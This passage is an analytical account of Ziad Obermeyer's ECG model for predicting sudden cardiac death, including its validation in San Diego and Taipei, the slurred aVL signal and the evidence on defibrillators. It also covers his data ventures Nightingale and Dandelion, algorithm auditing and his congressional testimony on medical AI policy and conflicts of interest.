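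### Tests in San Diego and Taipei

The team then ran the model, unchanged, on 251,858 ECGs from Sharp HealthCare, a health system in San Diego. They had no cause-of-death data there, so they checked whether, in the following year, doctors diagnosed ventricular fibrillation or tachycardia, the heart rhythms that cause sudden death. The AUC was 0.822, compared with 0.717 for the same outcome in Sweden. Of the riskiest 2.2% of American ECGs, 29.1% were followed by such a diagnosis within a year.

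It is odd for a model to do better abroad than at home. The paper's main explanation is that American records are more complete, because hospitals can charge more when they document these rhythms. At the same predicted risk, patients in San Diego were six times as likely as Swedes to have one on record. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the label depends partly on billing, the kind of measurement Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned about in 2017. The 29.1% is not an estimate of how many people would have died.

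The high-risk cut-off also transfers less reliably than the model's risk ranking. In the submitted version, the cut-off that defined the Swedish high-risk group classified 22.6% of the San Diego ECGs as high-risk. After retraining, the figure was 3.4%. A hospital that adopted the model would need to check the cut-off on its own patients.

The Taiwanese test was much smaller but had better information about causes. Staff at National Taiwan University Hospital in Taipei had investigated 257 cardiac arrests and attributed 96 of them to a disturbance of heart rhythm. The model distinguished these 96 patients from ordinary emergency patients with an AUC of 0.767, using ECGs typically recorded about a year before the arrest. For arrests with other causes, such as lung failure, its AUC was 0.582, not far above guessing. This difference is the best answer to the worry about death certificates, because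 a model that had only learned to recognise very sick people should have done about equally well on both kinds of arrest.

One anonymous referee called these outside tests "forced" and suggested moving them to the supplement or dropping them, because the patients and outcomes were so different from those in Sweden. The authors kept them, arguing that no single definition of sudden cardiac death is reliable and that each dataset makes up for a weakness in the others. They seem right, though none of the three shows how often the model would correctly predict sudden death in an American hospital.

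### The slurred signal in lead aVL

A neural network can produce a risk score from an ECG without indicating which features it used. Existing tools can highlight the part of the ECG that influenced the score, but they don't show what is wrong with it. Obermeyer's team built a second, generative model to draw how a high-risk ECG differs from a low-risk one.

This model compresses a heartbeat into 512 numbers and can draw a heartbeat from any such list. The researchers started with a real beat and changed its numbers slightly in the direction that most increased the first model's estimate of risk. Then they drew the new beat and repeated the process until the estimated risk reached the 90th percentile, or for at most 2,000 steps. This produced a series of tracings in which the estimated risk of one patient's heartbeat gradually rose while most of the beat's other features stayed the same. They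 did this for 56 beats.

Several of the changes were familiar signs of heart disease, but one was new, as far as the researchers know. It appeared in aVL, one of the 12 angles, called leads, from which a standard ECG records the heart. In this lead, a low-risk beat rises to a sharp peak and then drops steeply to a small dip below the baseline. In the high-risk version, the drop was slurred and the dip disappeared.

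To check that this was more than a quirk of the drawings, the team measured it in real ECGs. If $v_1,\dots,v_n$ are the voltages from the peak to the end of the main spike, one of their two measures is essentially

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\left|v_{i+1}-v_i\right|$$

which is large for a steep drop and small for a slurred one. Low values went with more sudden deaths in Sweden and more dangerous rhythms in San Diego, even after the team allowed for standard ECG measurements. The Taiwanese result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant.

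This signal is too weak for people to read their own risk from it. In the submitted version, the aVL measures alone had an AUC of about 0.58, against 0.84 for the full model. A referee was surprised that one lead should matter so much, so the team checked and found that models trained on any single lead scored between 0.78 and 0.82. The information is spread across the whole tracing, though the change is easiest to see in aVL.

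That led the authors to suspect fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue between heart muscle cells. Scar tissue doesn't conduct electricity, so many small patches of it would break up the electrical wave as it crossed the heart, more and more towards the end of each beat. So far the idea is supported only by a thought experiment and existing MRI scans from a small number of patients. Reviewers who didn't know the risk scores found faint, diffuse signs of scarring more often in the riskiest tenth. MRI often misses this kind of fibrosis, and only a biopsy can confirm it. Scientific American reported that nobody had yet done biopsies on these patients.

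The biomedical engineer Changxin Lai, who had been one of the study's peer reviewers, praised it in a commentary for moving "beyond prediction, towards scientific discovery" (quoted in Dockrill, 2026, *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*). That seems fair for the slurred signal, but the fibrosis explanation is still a hypothesis.

### Whether flagged patients should get defibrillators

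Finding people at high risk is only useful if something can be done for them. Some patients in the Swedish high-risk group already had defibrillators, so the authors compared their death rate with what one would expect. They fitted the equation

$$P(\text{sudden death})=a+b_1H+b_2D+b_3HD$$

with adjustments for age and sex. Here $H$ is 1 for a high-risk ECG and $D$ is 1 for a patient with a defibrillator. The first three terms give an expected rate of 6.65% for high-risk patients with the device. The last term, $b_3$, was −3.62 percentage points, which is 54.4% below the expected rate.

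This result is observational, and doctors don't assign defibrillators at random. As a check, the authors applied the same method to patients with reduced ejection fraction, for whom randomised trials have measured the benefit. The estimated reduction in sudden death was 67.5%, within the trials' range of 50% to 88%.

The results for deaths from all causes are a reason for caution. High-risk patients with defibrillators had a death rate 12.6 percentage points lower than expected, which is almost twice the expected rate of sudden cardiac death. A defibrillator can't prevent deaths from cancer or kidney failure. Unless death certificates failed to record a great many deaths from abnormal heart rhythms, much of the difference must come from doctors choosing patients who were likely to live longer anyway. The same selection could account for some of the 54.4%.

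Only a randomised trial can settle this, and Obermeyer and his coauthors call such a trial "crucial". Sumeet Chugh, who directs the Center for Cardiac Arrest Prevention at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that "there is much more research to be done" before doctors use such findings to select people for defibrillators. Patient Care Online (2026) told primary care doctors that the results were not yet a reason to change their practice.

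Obermeyer doesn't recommend a defibrillator based on the ECG alone either. He suggests using the model to decide who should have further tests, such as the usual ultrasound, and says that this way "you don't have to believe the AI at all". This is sensible, but many of the people the model is meant to find have a normal ejection fraction, so an ultrasound may wrongly reassure them. Monitoring their heart rhythm outside hospital, which the paper suggests, seems a better next step.

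A different ECG alert has been tested in a randomised trial. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports that 0.2% of high-risk patients died of heart causes when the alert was in use, compared with 2.4% in the control group. That alert prompted more intensive care and did not select people for surgery, so the trial doesn't show that a similar program would work for choosing who gets a defibrillator.

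Obermeyer's team is reportedly taking its own model into trials with Providence, an American health system, and the International Heart Institute of Montana. It is unclear whether either trial will randomly assign patients to receive defibrillators, which is necessary to establish whether the devices help them. Dockrill's article, from late November 2026, mentioned no trial results and still described the evidence on defibrillators as observational.

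Independent researchers would also have to repeat the work. The San Diego and Taiwanese ECGs came from two organisations Obermeyer co-founded, Dandelion Health and Nightingale Open Science. The team has published its code, but during peer review it declined to release the trained model, mainly because it was unsure how European privacy law would apply. One referee was "disappointed" because the results are hard to reproduce without the model. Obermeyer said he would prefer to release it and hoped to reconsider after publication. Even without the model, anyone with a set of ECGs and the patients' later outcomes can test the slurred signal with a few lines of arithmetic.

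## His data organisations and his advice to Congress

Obermeyer co-founded the two organisations that supplied the San Diego and Taiwanese ECGs because he thinks usable medical data are scarce. Mullainathan and Obermeyer, in *Health Data Platforms*, argue that this scarcity, rather than money or behaviour, explains why medicine has so few working AI tools. Obermeyer's usual example is his own cardiac research. In his written statement to the House Oversight Committee in December 2025, he said that building up the data took "a full 10 years" and that he ended up doing the work in Sweden, where it was quicker and easier despite European data rules. (When he spoke at the hearing, the ten years seemed to be the time the Swedish route took. The two versions don't quite match, but both put Sweden ahead of the United States.)

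American hospitals record a lot of data, but much of it never reaches a researcher. While setting up their non-profit, Obermeyer and Mullainathan found hospitals whose contracts let the companies storing their scans charge for every exported image. One top-ranked hospital began overwriting recordings from bedside monitors 24 hours after a patient went home. Hospital lawyers often read privacy law more strictly than it is written, because they get blamed for leaks but get no credit for discoveries. Many hospitals also record a death only if it happens there, and two-thirds of American deaths happen outside hospitals.

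### Nightingale Open Science

The non-profit Nightingale Open Science opened in December 2021 with $6 million. Its main backers included Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, according to Tech Brew's *A 40 terabyte dataset could make AI more useful to doctors* (2022). The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation and the financier Ken Griffin also gave money.

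Nightingale works with hospitals to link medical images to what later happened to the patient. Its breast cancer slides, for instance, come with the patients' outcomes as well as a pathologist's opinion, so a model can be trained to find signs that pathologists miss. The first five datasets also included ECGs for detecting unnoticed heart attacks and chest X-rays of Covid patients.

To get access to the data, researchers must prove who they are, show that they know how to handle sensitive data and sign an agreement that allows only non-profit research. They don't need approval for each project, which can take months elsewhere. The records have already been deidentified, and researchers can analyse them only on Nightingale's cloud computers. They can't download anything, and Nightingale can inspect every line of code they run.

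By 2024 the collection had grown from 40 to more than 160 terabytes, with users from over 50 countries, according to Chicago Booth's *Nightingale Open Science Expands Data Access*. The joint Berkeley–UCSF programme that Obermeyer helped found has since taken a lead role in hosting and managing it, in partnership with Booth's Center for Applied AI (announced in Chicago Booth's *Partnering to Advance the Future of AI in Health*). A university is a sensible host for a project that sells nothing. In *Comment*, an admiring response to the project, Papyan, Donoho and Donoho described it as a place that brings together donated data and donated research time. Their hopes for it depended on people using it "en masse".

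### Dandelion Health

Dandelion Health, a company founded around 2020, serves the commercial users whom Nightingale turns away. Elliott Green is its chief executive, and Obermeyer is a co-founder. Sanford Health's *Sanford partners with Dandelion, Sharp on new data platform* also named Obermeyer as chief scientific officer. Sharp HealthCare in San Diego and Sanford Health in South Dakota were the first health systems to contribute records, and Texas Health Resources joined later. Healthcare IT News' *Sharp Healthcare, Sanford Health first to join Dandelion Health Data Consortium* reported that developers get access to deidentified data and that an outside auditor helps protect patients' privacy.

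In 2023 the three systems had roughly 10 million patients. By May 2026 the network covered 73 hospitals and more than 15 million patients, according to *Dandelion Health* (Chowdhry, 2026). The company raised $14 million that month. It first offered data to people building medical AI, but in its announcement Dandelion Health (2026) described itself as a "clinical intelligence platform for life sciences" and put drug development first among its planned uses.

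### Testing other companies' algorithms

In June 2023 Dandelion began a free service that tests algorithms for accuracy and bias, with money from the Moore Foundation and the SCAN Foundation. A developer uploads an algorithm to Dandelion's computers. Dandelion runs it on held-out data and sends back a report on how well it performed overall and by region, race, ethnicity, age, gender and socioeconomic group.

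The breakdown matters because an average can hide poor performance in one group. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an algorithm catches 80% of heart failure cases among city patients and 60% among rural ones. If four-fifths of the cases are in cities, the developer can truthfully advertise an overall rate of 76%, but a rural hospital needs to know that the rate for rural patients is 60%.

It may never find out, though, because the report was confidential, according to Dandelion Health's news page. The service can therefore help a developer who wants to fix a problem, but it gives no protection against one who chooses not to disclose it.

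The American Heart Association AI Assessment Lab, now called AI TORCH, opened in 2025. Developers submit algorithms for heart disease or stroke, and the lab evaluates them with the association's methods and Dandelion's data. It then gives each developer a report on the algorithm's performance, safety and likely impact. The association hopes that its reputation will give hospitals confidence in algorithms that pass, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25*.

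One early report concerned software from the company Ultromics that looks for a kind of heart failure in which the ejection fraction stays normal. Ultromics announced that the software could have identified the condition 263 days earlier than standard practice did. This is an estimate, based on past patients' records, of how much sooner doctors could have known. It doesn't show whether they would have believed the software, or whether the patients would have done better.

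Such testing is clearly needed. In November 2025 the American Heart Association (2025) cited a survey in which only 61% of hospitals using predictive AI had first checked it on their own data, and fewer than half had tested it for bias. Dandelion Health itself says hospitals ask, "Does this work for my patients, practices, and infrastructure?" A central lab can't fully answer that question, because Dandelion's data come from other hospitals' patients.

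### Advice to the Senate, February 2024

Obermeyer first testified to Congress at a hearing of the Senate Finance Committee, whose Democratic chairman, Ron Wyden, had written to insurers after the 2019 bias study. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) made three recommendations. Developers should state exactly what their algorithm predicts, and if that is cost, they shouldn't be allowed to call it "health risks" or "health needs". Someone independent should test the algorithm on new data, overall and in legally protected groups. Public programmes such as Medicare should pay for AI according to the value it creates.

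None of this requires a company to reveal how its algorithm works. That is politically convenient, and it is also sensible, because a regulator who checks predictions against outcomes can detect a bias without knowing what caused it.

In an exchange published in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), Wyden asked how many patients biased algorithms still affected and suggested 100 million. Obermeyer didn't endorse the number, but said he had seen no evidence that companies had withdrawn the cost-predicting algorithms. He also said he didn't know whether the manufacturer he had helped was selling the repaired version or the original.

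His most detailed proposal, made in written answers after the hearing, was for Medicare to announce in advance what it would pay each time a health provider ran a certain kind of algorithm on a patient. Medicare would set the price well above the running cost, to attract investment, and lower it on a fixed schedule. Later it could pay for results, such as keeping patients off dialysis. An algorithm would qualify only if it met targets for accuracy and fairness on data its developer had never used.

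The pricing might work as follows, using invented numbers. Running an algorithm on 1,000 people with kidney disease lets doctors prevent two cases of dialysis, each worth $150,000 in savings and better health. Treating the people it flags costs $100,000 in total. The net value is $200,000, so Medicare could pay up to $200 per patient for the algorithm, which costs pennies to run.

### Three requests to the House, December 2025

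His second testimony was at a House Oversight Committee hearing on lowering the cost of health care. Republicans controlled the House by then and had invited him as their witness.

His first request was for easier access to data. American privacy law allows organisations to deidentify data in two ways. Under Safe Harbor, an organisation removes a fixed list of identifiers, such as names. Under Expert Determination, a specialist judges that the remaining risk of identifying someone is very small. Obermeyer said that companies hire consultants for Expert Determination because they are unsure how Safe Harbor applies to images and doctors' notes. He wanted the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to name fast, reliable methods that satisfy Safe Harbor. He also wanted HHS to stop record-system vendors from blocking access or charging excessive fees, and he wanted federal agencies to deliver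 data in "days, not months".

Second, he asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to judge medical AI mainly by how well it predicts in new and representative data. At present, an algorithm that reads ECG tracings counts as a medical device, while one that uses laboratory results for the same purpose is exempt. Approval costs nearly $1 million, he said, and his own lab would have to start a company to raise that money for its ECG model. Yet many approved products were tested on small datasets from a single hospital. He thought Congress should exempt all predictive algorithms from device rules if they meet standards for performance and safety.

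His third request was for Medicare to create payment codes for useful AI, open to any vendor's product. Medicare had already announced a payment model for chronic disease, called ACCESS, which he expected to reward health systems that use AI well. The FDA planned to relax its up-front approval requirements for AI devices in that model. Obermeyer welcomed both steps and asked for further action.

In both testimonies, Obermeyer called for independent testing and payment by value, and used sudden cardiac death as his main example. Citing different studies, he told the Senate that up to a third of patients with defibrillators never need them, and the House that two-thirds of the devices never fire. The biggest change was in his attention to bias, which took up about a page of the Senate statement but only a few phrases of the House one. In the House statement he instead complained of red tape,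 warned about the race with other countries and cited President Trump's AI Action Plan three times. In 2024 he had called for "direct regulatory oversight" of AI tools, and in 2025 he wanted them exempt from "burdensome device regulation". The two positions are compatible, since both include a performance test, but he was clearly choosing his emphasis for the audience.

### Accurate predictions and healthier patients

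In the House statement, Obermeyer summed up his test for the FDA as "Does AI predict what it says it does?" The algorithm in his 2019 study might well have passed, because it did predict cost. The Senate version of his advice is stronger because it would have forced the company to sell the product as a cost predictor, though someone would still have had to decide whether cost was the right thing to predict.

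A larger difficulty is that he suggested in his written statement to the House that a certain level of predictive performance could be enough for both approval and payment, although he wrote in a footnote that "a randomized trial is needed" to learn an AI tool's effect on patients' health. In the dialysis example, if doctors act on only half of the warnings, the algorithm is worth $100 per patient instead of $200, even though its accuracy is the same. Medicare can't set a price by value if it knows only the accuracy. His 2024 plan dealt with this better, because payment could eventually depend on results. At the House hearing he also asked for codes for tools "shown to improve outcomes", a higher standard than the one in his written statement.

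Other witnesses at the Senate hearing had made related objections. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, said regulators must look at both an algorithm and how staff use it. She mentioned an insurer whose human reviewers spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial that a non-AI algorithm had recommended. Mark Sendak, who builds and runs medical AI at Duke University, called third-party testing "necessary but not sufficient" and said every hospital must be able to oversee its own tools. Senator Bill Cassidy, himself a doctor, replied that a small rural hospital wouldn't do this. Sendak and Cassidy both seem right, which is a reason to want central testing but not to rely on it alone.

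Obermeyer claims that AI can improve care and cut costs at the same time, but some of the improvements would raise spending. Avoiding defibrillators for patients who don't need them saves money, but more patients would also get one because AI found that they need it, and he thinks doctors miss a great many of these patients. The economist Katherine Baicker, who shares much of his optimism, told the Senate Finance Committee that most highly cost-effective treatments still increase spending.

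House Democrats mostly objected to the subject of the hearing. Maxwell Frost said that new technology would not help people who were about to lose affordable insurance, and Sophia Tripoli of the consumer group Families USA agreed that people without insurance "are in no position to benefit" from it. This is a fair complaint about Congress's priorities, but not a reason to reject Obermeyer's proposals. Emily Randall, whose question was closer to his work, feared that a Medicare programme called WISeR would use AI to deny people care. She asked whether such systems need independent oversight, and Obermeyer answered, "Absolutely." The Republican Byron Donalds worried that much of the AI in health care was inflating bills, a risk that any new payment code would have to guard against.

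### The privacy case against looser access

Eric Burlison, the Republican who chaired the hearing, supported wider access but asked how to keep the data secure. Obermeyer answered that the trade-off between easy access and safety is "largely a product of using old technology", according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. He recommended modern, secure systems and strict enforcement of the law.

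Nightingale shows that such a system is feasible, but it doesn't remove every risk. Names are easy to delete from a table, where they have their own column, but in a doctor's note they can appear anywhere, and a description of an unusual accident may identify the patient without a name. If software removes 99.9% of the names from 10 million notes with one name each, 10,000 names remain. That may be tolerable on a locked platform where someone can see what each user does, but much less so if users can take the files anywhere. Obermeyer didn't ask HHS to allow the faster methods only on locked platforms.

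Senator Maria Cantwell raised another danger in a written question to Baicker. Language models sometimes leak the data they were trained on, and prosecutors could use leaked records against women who had travelled to another state for an abortion. A ban on downloads doesn't fully solve this, because a model trained on the platform may still contain some of the records when it leaves. Punishing the culprit afterwards would do little for the patient. Baicker's reply was mostly about the benefits of shared data, but she had testified that such large datasets need "much more specific and transparent Federal regulation". Obermeyer was asking for fewer permissions. Both requests could be met by giving researchers quick access and setting strict rules on what leaves the platform.

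### His commercial interest

All three of Obermeyer's requests could help Dandelion. Clearer deidentification rules would make its data cheaper to prepare. If the FDA required tests on new and representative data, developers would need someone to supply the data and run the tests. He offered Dandelion's work with the heart association as an example. Medicare payments would give developers more money to spend on data and testing.

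He disclosed in both testimonies that he was a co-founder of Dandelion, but didn't say whether he owned shares. He and Mullainathan had declared equity in the company in 2022. In the House, he named Dandelion at the start of his written and spoken statements. In the Senate, he mentioned it only in one footnote to his written statement and one to his later answers, each time as an example of a solution.

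This is a reason to check his proposals, but it doesn't make them wrong. He wrote about faulty medical data in 2017, well before Dandelion existed. Some of his proposals would also help Dandelion's competitors, since a company that could get federal records in days, or scans from a hospital at cost, would have less need to buy data from Dandelion. He also told the House that the FDA could do the testing itself.

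A more practical worry is that Dandelion both supplies data to developers and tests their products. If a developer has trained its algorithm on some of Dandelion's records, those patients no longer provide a fair test of it, and only Dandelion may be able to detect the overlap. An evaluator that hopes to sell data to the same developers also has a motive to judge their products leniently. Congress could reduce both problems by requiring evaluators to keep test patients out of everything they sell and to publish every result, including failures. Publishing the results would be consistent with Obermeyer's testimony to the House that public benchmarks "kept AI developers honest".
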